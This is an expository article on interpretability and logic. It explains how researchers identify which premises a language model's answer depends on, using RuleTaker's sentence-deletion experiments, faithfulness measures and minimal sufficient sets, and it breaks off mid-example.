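# Identifying the facts that a neural model's answer depends on

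## The question, and the concepts needed to ask it

Neural language models often answer questions about material supplied with the question, such as a list of rules, a contract, or a set of search results. Usually only a small part of that material is relevant to a given answer. Researchers try to identify that part either by changing the input and recording the effect on the answer, or by having the model name the relevant facts. Their work draws on logic, to determine what a conclusion requires, and on interpretability, the study of how neural models arrive at their outputs.

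Five sentences are enough to set up the problem:

- Bob is big.
- Big people are rough.
- Rough people are green.
- Dave is young.
- Young people are kind.

Suppose we are told that Bob is big, big people are rough, rough people are green, Dave is young, and young people are kind. It follows from the first three statements that Bob is rough and therefore green, and the last two play no part in the argument. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) used a longer version of this example to introduce RuleTaker, the experiment that began this line of research.

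### Theories and proofs

A premise is a fact or rule, stated as a sentence, from which a conclusion may follow. For example, "Bob is big" is a fact and "Big people are rough" is a rule. The full set of facts and rules that a model receives with a question is called a theory, which in this field does not imply conjecture.

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines exactly what a theory can prove. A theory can prove a statement if it contains the statement as a fact, or if it contains a rule that has the statement as its conclusion and whose conditions the theory can also prove. For example, to prove "Bob is green" with the rule "Rough people are green", one must first prove "Bob is rough". That follows from the rule "Big people are rough" and "Bob is big", which the theory contains as a fact. A proof consists of the facts, the rules, and the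 intermediate conclusions that link them. Its depth is the length of its longest chain of rule applications, and a statement's depth is that of its shallowest proof. "Bob is green" has depth 2, "Bob is rough" has depth 1, and "Bob is big" has depth 0 because proving it requires no rules.

Depth depends on what counts as a single step. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, discuss a case with exactly the same form as the Bob theory. A reasoner that may combine two general rules can first merge "Big people are rough" and "Rough people are green" into "Big people are green", and then apply that rule to Bob. This proof also has two steps, but it shares neither of them with the proof above. Both proofs use the same three premises, and the conclusion doesn't follow if any of them is missing. In this case, at least, the premises that the conclusion needs are better defined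 than the steps.

The theory cannot prove that Bob is kind. "Young people are kind" would make him so if he were young, but nothing in the theory leads to "Bob is young". RuleTaker's questions use the closed-world assumption, under which whatever a theory cannot prove counts as false, so the correct answer is "false". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) illustrates the assumption with a travel agent who finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in a database and tells the client that there is none, taking for granted that the database is complete. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, later made a version of the data under the open-world assumption, where the answer to whether Bob is kind is "unknown".

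The closed-world assumption makes it hard to identify the facts behind some answers. "Bob is green" has a proof, and the premises of that proof are the facts behind the answer. "Bob is kind", however, is false because no proof of it exists, and that depends on the whole theory rather than on any two or three sentences. Rules that contain "not" add a further difficulty. Clark and colleagues give an example that they concede clashes with intuition. From the single sentence "If my car does not have gas then it is not working", closed-world reasoning concludes that the car is not working, because nothing proves that it has gas. The conclusion thus depends partly on the absence of a sentence. Much of the research therefore concentrates on provable statements in theories without negation.

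### What the conclusion needs and what the model used

Logical dependence relates a conclusion to the premises it needs in order to follow. "Bob is green" depends on its three premises whether or not any model receives them, and a theorem prover can work out this dependence exactly. Model reliance relates a model's answer to the parts of its input that produced it. This relation is causal and specific to one trained network, and two networks that give identical answers can rely on different parts of the input.

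Suppose a model outputs "green" for every Bob. It gives the right answer for the Bob in the example without relying on any of the three sentences that prove that answer. Deleting "Bob is big" changes the correct answer to "false", but the model's answer stays the same.

Datasets can reward something close to such a model. Juran and colleagues examined the ProofWriter test questions whose statement the theory either proves or refutes. Of the refuted statements, 96% contain a negation (as in "Bob is not green"), compared with 7% of the proved ones. A procedure that checks for a negation and ignores the theory therefore scores 0.945.

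Zhang and colleagues found a subtler version in a trained model. They generated small logic puzzles either by choosing rules at random and computing which statements came out true, or by first deciding which statements should be true and then choosing rules to fit. They trained BERT, an early language model, on puzzles with the truth values chosen first. It scored 99% or better at every depth on new puzzles of the same kind, but 53% on depth-2 puzzles with the rules chosen first, although the logic was the same. BERT has the capacity to solve all such puzzles, since the researchers also constructed by hand a set of weights that does so. They attribute the failure to statistical regularities, the simplest of which is that a given statement is more likely to have a proof when the puzzle has more rules. A model that exploits this regularity relies, in a loose sense, on every rule in the puzzle,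 including "Young people are kind".

A model also relies on its input when its answer is wrong. Clark and colleagues trained one model only on questions that a lookup could settle, and it learned to output "false" for every fact not explicitly given. It was right on about 10% of depth-4 questions. Given the Bob theory, such a model would correctly answer that Bob is not kind and wrongly answer that he is not green, and it would reach both answers in the same way. There is no proof that Bob is not green, but something in the input still produced that answer.

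These are small models from 2020 and 2022, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Juran and colleagues also built puzzles in which every planned step is unavoidable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, correctly labelled every proved or refuted statement in these puzzles, at every length up to 20 steps, and rarely mislabelled statements that the premises leave open. A surface cue seems unlikely to explain that result. But gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, fell from 0.89 on the shortest proofs to 0.10 on the longest. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) finds that the gap between correct answers and faithful reasoning shrinks in the best and largest models.

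The gap between dependence and reliance is still wide on questions about the real world, including for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took five benchmarks of questions that require combining facts from several places in a text, and removed the evidence for one step at a time. Averaged over three current models, the removal prevented a correct answer in only 16.6% to 48.9% of cases, depending on the benchmark. A model can still recall the answer from its training, find other evidence in the text, or exploit a cue in the wording. Greater capability therefore seems to remove one cause of the gap but leave others, and a model that has learned more facts in training has more ways to answer without using those in the text.

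Tao and colleagues name a closely related pair of ideas. Evidence is "conceptually" necessary when the text that remains without it contains no sufficient path to the answer. It is "behaviorally" necessary for a given model when that model answers correctly with the evidence and incorrectly without it. They also note that their deletion test shows whether the model still answers correctly, not whether it internally used the deleted passage. Deletion therefore gives only indirect evidence of reliance, though that evidence is sometimes strong.

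An explanation that correctly identifies what a model relied on is usually called faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and contrast it with a plausible one, which convinces people. The three-sentence proof is a highly plausible but wholly unfaithful explanation of the always-green model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot supply the correct answers for a test of faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that these measures rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

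### What a model outputs

Tests of reliance check for changes in a model's output, so what counts as the output matters. Almost all the models tested are transformers, neural networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process each token using others around it.

A transformer classifier takes in the theory and the statement and returns a label based on a numerical score. The model that Clark and colleagues trained produces a single score for each question, and a score above zero counts as "true". The standard conversion to a probability gives 0.5 for a score of 0, about 0.73 for a score of 1 and more than 0.99 for a score of 6. If deleting a sentence lowers the score from 6 to 1, the label is still "true", so a test that records only labels will show no effect.

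At each position in a text, a generative language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, one token is selected and added, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers generally use the logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum, and measure it in nats. A drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to questions about what one person believes another person believes. Where the model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph that decides the question lowered the answer's log-probability by 16.7 nats in the model Gemma and 12.1 in Qwen3. A drop of 12.1 nats divides the probability by about 180,000. Hiding random paragraphs lowered the log-probability by 0.06 and 0.02 nats.

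Generated text can also include a proof, a list of premises, or a reasoning trace, which is the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. A correct final answer does not show that the steps are sound. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks each step of a trace against the supplied text, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the correct answer. In some of these, the model had used something memorised in training instead of what the text provided, and the two happened to agree.

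### Scoring a list of premises

Suppose a method returns four premises for "Bob is green": "Bob is big", "Big people are rough", "Dave is young" and "Young people are kind". The standard way to score this list is to compare it with the gold premises, which a theorem prover or a human annotator has marked as correct. Here the gold premises are the three sentences of the proof.

Precision is the share of the listed premises that are correct, here 2 out of 4, or 0.5. Recall is the share of the correct premises that are listed, here 2 out of 3, or about 0.67. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which stays close to the lower of the two and is about 0.57 here. Exact match, a stricter measure, is 1 if the list and the gold premises are identical and 0 otherwise, so this list scores 0. Tafjord and colleagues score whole proofs similarly, giving no credit unless a proof exactly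 matches one of the gold proofs.

Recall means little by itself, since a method that returned the entire theory would always score 1. On realistic data, that method would have very low precision, because most of a theory usually goes unused. Juran and colleagues found that 85% to 90% of the facts in ProofWriter are unused.

A theorem prover's gold premises are the facts that a conclusion logically depends on. High precision and recall against them show that a method has found what the conclusion needs, but not that it has found what the model used. If the always-green model were trained to print the three correct premises after each answer, it would score a perfect F1. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human gold labels to evaluate faithfulness, because such labels reflect what people think the model should do, and a test of faithfulness has to work for wrong answers as well as right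 ones.

### Uses of the list

A reader who knows which facts an answer rests on can check them, correct the wrong ones, or reject the answer. Researchers have given versions of this reason from the start. Clark and colleagues hoped that users would teach a system by supplying missing facts and correcting wrong ones it had used. Tafjord and colleagues wanted proofs so that people could verify a system's conclusions. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) look for the parts of a text that led a model to generate a particular statement, a task they call context attribution. They use the results to help verify the statement and to detect text planted to mislead the model.

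The relation the reader needs depends on the use. The logically necessary premises are enough to check whether "Bob is green" is warranted, however the model reached that answer, but they may not be enough to correct the model. If big people turn out to be smooth, a user might replace "Big people are rough" and expect a new answer, but the always-green model would still output "green". Whether a list of facts also explains the answer is a harder question, but a mistaken list can do harm even while that question is unsettled. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an account of the reasons, and who believes the account reflects how the model reached its prediction. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful account may be the worst outcome.

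## Removing one sentence at a time: the RuleTaker experiment

Clark and colleagues tested whether a transformer could learn to draw conclusions from theories, which are sets of facts and rules written in English. They called the resulting models RuleTakers. They also asked whether such a model can identify the facts an answer depends on. To find out, they reused the results of a robustness check in which they had deleted sentences from the theories one at a time.

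### Generating the theories

A program generated each theory by choosing 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules at random. Some theories describe people and their attributes ("Alan is blue"), and others describe animals that chase, eat or visit one another. Each rule has one or two conditions. In half of the theories, facts and rules may contain "not".

The program then applied the rules repeatedly until they produced no new statements. This gave every statement that the theory can prove, and the program recorded all the proofs of each one. It discarded theories that contradicted themselves or lacked a proof of the required depth. Templates turned the remaining theories into English.

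The questions are statements to label true or false. For the Bob theory, the program might choose "Bob is green", which is provable and therefore true, and "Bob is not green", which is false. It would also include statements that are not provable from the theory, such as "Bob is kind", which count as false under the closed-world assumption. It would negate some of these unprovable statements to produce true ones, such as "Dave is not big". About half of the statements containing "not" are true, so a model cannot determine the label from that word alone.

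Clark and colleagues generated five datasets of 100,000 questions each, which differ in how deep the proofs go. The deepest, DMax, has questions up to depth 5. No theory appears in both the training and test data.

### Training on true and false alone

Clark and colleagues started with RoBERTa, a transformer with about 355 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that had already learned general English from a large body of text. They trained it further on reading-comprehension questions from examinations, and then on their own puzzles. For each puzzle, the model received the theory and the statement, and training adjusted it towards the correct label. The generator recorded the proofs, but the training data did not include them or otherwise mark which sentences mattered, so any match between the model's behaviour and the proofs had to come from learning to get the labels right.

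The model trained on DMax labelled 99.2% of its test questions correctly. A model trained only on proofs up to depth 3 still got 97.6% of the depth-5 questions right. Clark and colleagues claim only that the model reproduces a formal reasoner's outputs, and leave open whether this amounts to reasoning.

### Deleting every sentence in turn

A critical sentence is one that appears in every proof of a statement. In the Bob theory, "Bob is green" has a single proof, so all three sentences in that proof are critical. If the theory also contained the fact "Bob is rough", the statement would have a second, shorter proof, and only "Rough people are green" would appear in both. Clark and colleagues call all other sentences irrelevant, including those that appear in some proofs but not all.

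Leave-one-out removal deletes each sentence in turn, runs the model on the rest, and restores the sentence before deleting the next. The original theory has five sentences, so testing "Bob is green" takes five runs. A model that follows the logic changes its answer to "false" in the three runs where a critical sentence is deleted and still answers "true" in the other two.

The test covered the 5,904 provable statements in the negation-free half of the DMax test set. Each theory had about 19 sentences, so removing them one at a time gave 113,978 deletions. Of these, 20,746 removed a critical sentence, or about 3.5 per statement.

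| Sentence deleted | Number of deletions | Correct answer afterwards | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 20,746 | False | 81.2% |
| Irrelevant | 93,232 | True | 99.6% |
| Either | 113,978 | Depends on the sentence | 96.3% |

In 20,549 of the critical deletions, the model had correctly output "true" for the full theory. Its answer flipped to "false" in 16,654 of them, which is 81%. In the other 3,895, it went on outputting "true" for a statement that no longer had a proof. (The table has 81.2% because it also counts 187 deletions where the model had wrongly output "false" from the start, and the deletion made that answer correct.)

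The overall score of 96.3% is less impressive than it looks. Irrelevant deletions outnumber critical ones by more than four to one, so a model that output "true" every time would score 81.8% on the same collection. The critical deletions are the informative ones. Clark and colleagues describe the model as moderately robust on these, noting that a theorem prover would flip its answer every time.

### From flips to a map of the theory

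Highlighting the sentences in the theory whose deletion flips the answer to a question shows what that answer depends on. Clark and colleagues found that 98% of the sentences that caused a flip were critical. They then compared each question's flip-causing sentences with its critical sentences. Average precision was 98.7%, average recall 86.9% and F1 92.4%, and the two sets matched exactly for over 70% of questions.

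One of their two printed examples shows a failure. The statement is "The squirrel is green", and the proof needs five sentences:

- The lion eats the squirrel.
- If something eats the squirrel then it is rough.
- All rough things are young.
- The lion sees the squirrel.
- If something sees the squirrel and it is young then the squirrel is green.

The lion eats the squirrel, so the lion is rough and therefore young. Because the lion is young and also sees the squirrel, the squirrel is green. Deleting any of the five sentences in this proof breaks it, but only two of those deletions flipped the model's answer. Deleting an irrelevant rule also flipped it. Judging by the order in which Clark and colleagues number the highlighted sentences, this rule must be "If something is green then it is big", which could apply to the squirrel only once it was already green. Two of the three sentences identified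 this way are correct, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/5, and F1 is 0.5.

The better figure to use for average F1 is 92.4%, although the introduction to the same paper gives 94%. The 92.4% comes from the section that reports the experiment and is exactly what the F1 formula yields for average precision and average recall. Averaging each question's F1 score over the same data could not give a higher number. The 94% may be left over from an earlier run.

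Deleting a critical sentence flipped the answer 81% of the time, yet average recall is 86.9%, because the two figures weight questions differently. The 81% pools all the deletions, so a question with six critical sentences counts six times as much as a question with one. Average recall counts every question equally. Suppose one question has a single critical sentence, and deleting it flips the answer, while another has five, and deleting three of them, one at a time, flips the answer. Average recall is then (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, while the pooled share is 4/6, or 0.67. The pooled figure can be lower only if recall is worse on questions with more critical sentences, so the longer proofs must account for a disproportionate share of the misses.

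The misses also cluster within questions. If every critical deletion had an independent 81% chance of causing a flip, only about half of the lists would contain all the critical sentences. A later comparison in *PROVER* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) found that 74.5% of the lists are exactly right. Since recall averages 86.9% over all questions, it must average about 49% on the remaining quarter, so most lists are perfect and the rest tend to be rather poor.

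### What the F1 grades

Clark and colleagues conclude that the model is "largely able" to identify which facts an answer depends on. This wording is misleading because it is the experimenter who identifies the facts, by comparing about 20 of the model's "true" or "false" outputs. During each run, the model has no access to the other runs, and nothing in its training rewarded it for keeping track of premises.

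The trained classifier always gives the same output for the same input, so the list is a complete and exact record of which single deletions flip the answer. A low F1 therefore means that the model's answers depart from the logic, whereas for a method that estimates what a model relied on, it might mean that the estimate is wrong. In the squirrel example, each of the three missing sentences and the one superfluous rule corresponds to a shortened theory that the model labelled incorrectly. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the scores reflect the model's errors when they call them an alternative view of the robustness data.

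So the F1 of 92.4% measures the model's reasoning, and the list with an F1 of 0.5 describes the model as accurately as the lists with a perfect F1. Someone who wanted to flip the squirrel answer by deleting one sentence would need that list of three sentences, and would often fail using the five-sentence proof. For the always-green model, recall is zero because the list is empty, but an empty list is correct, since the answer depends on no single sentence.

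The exactness applies only to labels, not to the scores behind them, and only to single deletions. Removing two sentences together may still change an answer that stays the same when either is removed alone.

Clark and colleagues do not directly investigate why the model kept outputting "true" in 3,895 cases, but another of their results offers a clue. On hand-written rules about electrical circuits, the DMax model scored only 76.7% on the largest set. Almost all of the failures by the models trained on deeper proofs involved statements that some rule would have established if its conditions had held. Clark and colleagues trace these errors to a type of question that was very rare in the training data. Removing a critical sentence from a theory creates a similar case, because most of the proof remains. A model that had partly learned to output "true" when a theory contains most of a proof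 would do well on ordinary test questions and fail on some of these. The regularities that Zhang and colleagues found in BERT's training puzzles could also contribute, since deleting one sentence hardly changes the number of rules.

### The problem of negation

Clark and colleagues left out theories with negation because deleting a sentence from them can make a false statement true. For example, one of their test theories, a well-known logic puzzle about birds, contains the rule "If someone is a bird and not abnormal then they can fly" and another rule that wounded birds are abnormal. Colin is a bird and is wounded, so "Colin can fly" is false. Deleting "Colin is wounded" removes the only proof that he is abnormal, so "Colin can fly" becomes true. This cannot happen in a theory without negation, because deleting a sentence can only remove proofs.

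The circuit rules show that the definition of a critical sentence breaks down as well. Take two facts and two rules:

- The circuit has a switch.
- The switch is on.
- A circuit with a switch is complete when the switch is on.
- A circuit without a switch is always complete.

The only proof of "The circuit is complete" uses both facts and the rule about the switch being on. "The circuit has a switch" is critical by definition because it appears in every proof. But if it is removed, the closed-world assumption implies that the circuit has no switch, so the last rule applies and the circuit is still complete. A model that still answered "true" would be right, but the scoring would count this as a miss.

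The test is also restricted to provable statements. When a statement has no proof and the theory has no negation, deleting sentences cannot create a proof, so the correct list is always empty. The test therefore cannot show what a correct answer of "false" depends on, even though such answers made up a large part of the training data.

### PROVER's repeat and two criticisms

Saha and colleagues' model, PROVER, uses the same RoBERTa base but also learns from the recorded proofs and outputs a proof with each answer. In an appendix, they applied leave-one-out removal to it, using the same questions without negation. The test uses only PROVER's true/false answers, not its proofs.

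| | Exact lists | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | 74.5% | 98.7% | 86.9% | 92.4% |
| PROVER | 78.1% | 98.7% | 87.2% | 92.6% |

Training on proofs made little difference to how the answers respond to deletions. The share of exact lists rose by 3.6 points, but recall hardly changed, so PROVER's recall on questions where its list is not exact must be lower than RuleTaker's on the equivalent questions (an average of about 42%, against 49%). These results are only slight evidence that a model that has learned to produce the right premises bases its answers on them more consistently.

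One of Saha and colleagues' two criticisms of the method is that it does not work for theories with negation. This is true of the scoring that Clark and colleagues used, but sentences can be deleted from any theory, and a theorem prover can work out the correct answer for each shortened version. One could then check whether the model's answer changes exactly when the correct answer does. In the circuit example, the model should keep its answer when "The circuit has a switch" is deleted and change it when "The switch is on" is deleted. Deletion cannot reveal that an answer depends on the absence of something, such as any proof that a bird is abnormal, because testing for that requires adding sentences.

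The other criticism is that leave-one-out removal yields only a set of facts and rules, without the chain of reasoning that connects them. This is also correct, and it is a real shortcoming for a reader who wants to check an argument. An experimenter can still recover part of the chain by deleting "Big people are rough" and checking whether the answers for the intermediate conclusion, "Bob is rough", and the final one, "Bob is green", both change. The written proof that Saha and colleagues propose as an alternative does supply the chain, but it is a second output alongside the answer. Even a correct proof does not establish that the answer came from it, whereas a change in the answer after a deletion is at least a direct effect of that deletion.

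### Deletion tests on newer models

The full test deletes every sentence of a theory in turn and compares the deletions that flip the answer with all the proofs. No one appears to have published a repeat of it on a model from 2025 or 2026, though it would take only about 20 short queries per question. The newer experiments delete one or two chosen pieces of the input, or use a different kind of material.

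Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) ran the experiment closest in form to RuleTaker's, in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*. In their basic theory, which resembles RuleTaker's, Anne is green or blue, either colour makes her cold, and further rules make her rough, then young, then nice. They deleted either a redundant rule or one that the later conclusions need. BERT and two small generative models, Qwen2 and TinyLlama, scored 1.00 on the full theories and 1.00 after a redundant deletion, but only 0.25 to 0.295 after an essential one. These figures are not comparable with RuleTaker's 81%, because a theory counts as correct only if the model answers all of its questions correctly, so a model that got three out of four right would score zero. After training that included theories with missing rules, Qwen2 and the larger Qwen3-8B both scored 1.00 on new examples from the same template. This suggests that the failure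 to flip the answer comes largely from the training data rather than from a fixed limit of such models.

*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) removed supporting facts from ProofWriter theories after the model had answered once. Qwen3-4B never gave the correct new answer, while Phi-4-mini gave it in two thirds of these cases. However, both models are small, and the test had only 20 items across four kinds of edit. The earlier answer also remained in the conversation, which may have made the models more likely to repeat it.

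Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, tested larger models with deletions in a different kind of problem. They used 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. In one puzzle, only one example contains the Pali word *hoti* ("is"), which two of the questions require. They deleted the example that the most questions depended on in this way, and told the models to abstain if the information was insufficient. GPT-5.4 never abstained because of such a deletion, Gemini 3 Flash did so on two puzzles and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on eleven. On the puzzles they attempted, the models' average scores fell by only 2 to 9 percentage points. Much of that stability is expected, because one deletion usually affects only a few of a puzzle's questions. A more telling result is that on 21 puzzles Gemini scored at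 least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. The puzzles are public, so Gemini may have memorised some answers, and it may also have reconstructed missing words from related forms.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, obtained a similar result with computer-generated yes/no questions about cause and effect. These questions have no definite answer without a description of which variables influence which, yet removing it lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by at most 4.2 points. When the researchers removed probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues attribute this to patterns that the generator leaves in the questions and that models could have learned from public copies of the data. The same concern applies to RuleTaker, whose data has been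 public since 2020, so a repeat of the removal test would need theories from a new generator to be convincing.

Clarke and colleagues also ran a true leave-one-out test, but on tokens instead of sentences. They deleted each token of a question in turn and ran GPT-5.2 100 times on each version. On one question that the model had always answered correctly, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced its accuracy to about zero, although no theory of causation gives that word any role. Unlike RuleTaker, a generative model can give different answers to the same input, so a single changed answer may be due to chance, and the map has to be estimated from repeated runs.

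An unchanged answer is also harder to interpret in newer systems. *SELD* (2026), a study of what gets lost when software shortens a text before a model reads it, includes single-sentence deletions on 2,414 questions. When deleting the key sentence left the answer unchanged, it lowered the answer's likelihood more than a control deletion of equal length did in only 53.9% of cases, where chance would give 50%. A detector designed to pick out the key deletion did so in 82.7%. Recording probabilities instead of labels can therefore still miss effects that labels hide.

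These results, which might suggest that current models respond too little to missing information, come mostly from material where the models can draw on memory or on patterns in the data. Juran and colleagues found that, on freshly generated logic puzzles, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rarely mislabelled statements that the premises neither prove nor disprove. A statement falls into this category when its proof loses a critical sentence, so such a model would probably score far above RuleTaker's 81%.

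Models can also change an answer they should keep. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, asked ten open-weight models a question, told them to disregard a piece of the evidence, and asked again. In one task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. When the researchers withdrew candidate B's priority and another candidate had the highest score, the models switched correctly 93.1% of the time. When B had the highest score, and so remained the right choice, they chose B only 46.7% of the time. A short written explanation before the answer raised this to 74.5%. The withdrawn sentence stayed in the conversation, so it was not truly deleted, and some models may have taken the withdrawal of B's priority to mean that B was no longer eligible. RuleTaker kept its answer after more than 99% of the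 deletions that should not have changed it, but most of those deletions removed a sentence irrelevant to the conclusion, whereas B's priority had been a sufficient reason for choosing B.

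## Necessary facts, sufficient sets and redundancy

The idea of a critical sentence, one that every proof uses, works well for a statement with a single proof. To see what happens when there are two, add two sentences about Bob's weight to the theory:

- Bob is big.
- Big people are rough.
- Rough people are green.
- Dave is young.
- Young people are kind.
- Bob is heavy.
- Heavy people are rough.

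"Bob is green" now has two proofs of three sentences each. One uses "Bob is big", the other uses "Bob is heavy", and they share only "Rough people are green". If someone deletes "Bob is big", the other proof still shows that Bob is green, and the same is true for each of the other three sentences that belong to just one proof. Leave-one-out removal therefore finds only "Rough people are green", which doesn't prove anything about Bob on its own. For "Bob is rough" it finds nothing, because the two proofs of that statement have no sentence in common.

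Redundancy means that two or more separate sets of premises each suffice for the same answer. In RuleTaker's data, some of the deepest questions have over 3,000 proofs, according to Tafjord and colleagues, who worked with every possible proof of each answer. Counts can get this high because the alternatives for each step multiply, so a conclusion that needs three intermediate conclusions, each reachable in two ways, has eight proofs. We can't tell from the 3,000 figure how many questions have more than one proof, but when a question has thousands, the critical sentences may be a small part of what supports the answer.

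### Sufficient sets and answer-changing sets

A sufficient set is a set of premises that yields the same answer when everything else is gone. The whole theory is always one. A minimal sufficient set is a sufficient set from which nothing more can go, and the extended theory has two for "Bob is green":

- "Bob is big", "Big people are rough" and "Rough people are green"
- "Bob is heavy", "Heavy people are rough" and "Rough people are green"

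A smallest sufficient set has the fewest sentences of any sufficient set. Both sets above qualify, but a minimal set is not always a smallest one. If the theory also stated "Bob is rough", that fact and "Rough people are green" would form a sufficient set of two sentences. The sets of three would still be minimal, since removing any sentence from either would make it insufficient, but they would no longer be smallest.

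An answer-changing set is a group of premises whose joint removal changes the answer, with no member to spare. Here there are five:

- "Rough people are green"
- "Bob is big" and "Bob is heavy"
- "Bob is big" and "Heavy people are rough"
- "Big people are rough" and "Bob is heavy"
- "Big people are rough" and "Heavy people are rough"

To stop the theory from proving that Bob is green, one must remove the shared rule or break both routes.

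These definitions apply to a model as well as to a theorem prover, and the results can differ. Suppose a model has never learned to use rules about heavy people. Its answer has only one minimal sufficient set, the one that starts from "Bob is big", and deleting any of those three sentences changes the answer, even though the theory is redundant. For the always-green model, the empty set is sufficient and there is no answer-changing set.

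### How the two families determine each other

All the answer-changing sets can be worked out from all the minimal sufficient sets, and vice versa. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection, and the answer-changing sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets. "Rough people are green" is in both routes, so it is a hitting set by itself. Every other minimal hitting set contains one sentence from each route.

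The proof assumes monotonicity, meaning that adding sentences to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. Removing a group of sentences changes the answer exactly when the remaining sentences are not sufficient. This happens exactly when no minimal sufficient set remains intact, which means that the group included at least one sentence from each. By the same reasoning, a set is sufficient if and only if it contains at least one sentence from every group whose removal changes the answer.

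The result comes from the study of faulty equipment. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, considered a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1, but it outputs a sum digit of 1 and a carry of 0. This contradicts the assumption that every gate works. It also contradicts two smaller groups of assumptions: that both exclusive-or gates work, and that the first exclusive-or gate, the second "and" gate and the "or" gate all work. Reiter calls such groups conflict sets.

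A diagnosis is a minimal set of gates whose failure would remove the contradiction, and Reiter proved that the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. This circuit has three diagnoses. The first exclusive-or gate may be faulty, or the second may be faulty together with either the "or" gate or the second "and" gate. Conflict sets correspond to sufficient sets of premises, and diagnoses correspond to answer-changing sets. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later showed that Reiter's published procedure for listing diagnoses could miss some of them, and supplied a corrected procedure.

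In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) applied the theorem to machine-learning classifiers. Here the premises are the values of an input's features, such as a loan applicant's income and age. Adnan Darwiche and his co-authors had already studied minimal sufficient sets of features, which they called "PI-explanations" and "sufficient reasons". These sets answer "Why this prediction?" Ignatiev and colleagues showed that they are the minimal hitting sets of the sets that answer "Why not another?"

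A sentence forms an answer-changing set by itself exactly when it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, so leave-one-out removal finds only the sentences that all minimal sufficient sets share. As Marques-Silva points out in the survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some answer-changing set. Taken together, the minimal sufficient sets therefore contain the same sentences as the answer-changing sets, including "Bob is big" but not "Dave is young".

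Redundancy is normal in ordinary classifiers too. Ignatiev and colleagues listed every minimal sufficient set for thousands of predictions by models made of small decision trees, on six public datasets. The average number of sets per prediction ranged from 1.8 on a loan dataset to 59.2 on a German credit dataset. Someone who asks why the German credit model rejected an applicant could therefore receive any of about 59 correct answers on average, none of which contains another.

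### The deletion algorithm

A simple procedure finds one minimal sufficient set:

1. Run the model on the whole theory and record its answer.
2. Remove one sentence and run the model on what is left.
3. If the answer is the same, leave that sentence out for good. If it changes, put the sentence back.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every sentence has had one turn.

Only step 3 differs from leave-one-out removal, which always puts the sentence back. A theorem prover that works through the extended theory in the order given above produces this record:

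| Sentence removed | Answer for "Bob is green" | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is big | True | Leave out |
| Big people are rough | True | Leave out |
| Rough people are green | False | Put back |
| Dave is young | True | Leave out |
| Young people are kind | True | Leave out |
| Bob is heavy | False | Put back |
| Heavy people are rough | False | Put back |

The three remaining sentences are the proof through Bob's weight. The procedure took eight runs, one for the original answer and one for each sentence. A RuleTaker theory of 19 sentences would take 20, so finding a minimal sufficient set takes no more runs than making a leave-one-out list. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* traces the procedure to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant and mentions an argument that the procedure is implicit in nineteenth-century work.

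The result depends on the order of deletion. If the procedure removes "Bob is big" first, it breaks the proof through his size and must keep the proof through his weight. If it removes "Bob is heavy" first, it returns the other proof. In general, the procedure eliminates the proof containing whichever of the four unshared sentences it removes first. Two researchers who run the same procedure on the same model can therefore publish different lists and both be right. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* similarly notes that some disagreements between explanation methods may only reflect different minimal sufficient sets.

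The procedure can also start from any set already known to be sufficient, so it can trim a list of facts supplied by a person or a model. If the model being studied still gives its original answer when it sees only the listed facts, the procedure removes any that are superfluous, and if the answer changes, the list is incomplete.

### When adding a sentence changes the answer back

One pass is enough only if the model is monotone. A sentence that the procedure puts back was needed at that moment, and under monotonicity it remains needed as the rest of the theory shrinks. Rules with "not" or "unless" break this guarantee. Take a simplified version of the birds puzzle:

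- Colin is a bird.
- A bird can fly unless it is abnormal.
- Colin is wounded.
- A wounded bird is abnormal unless it has recovered.
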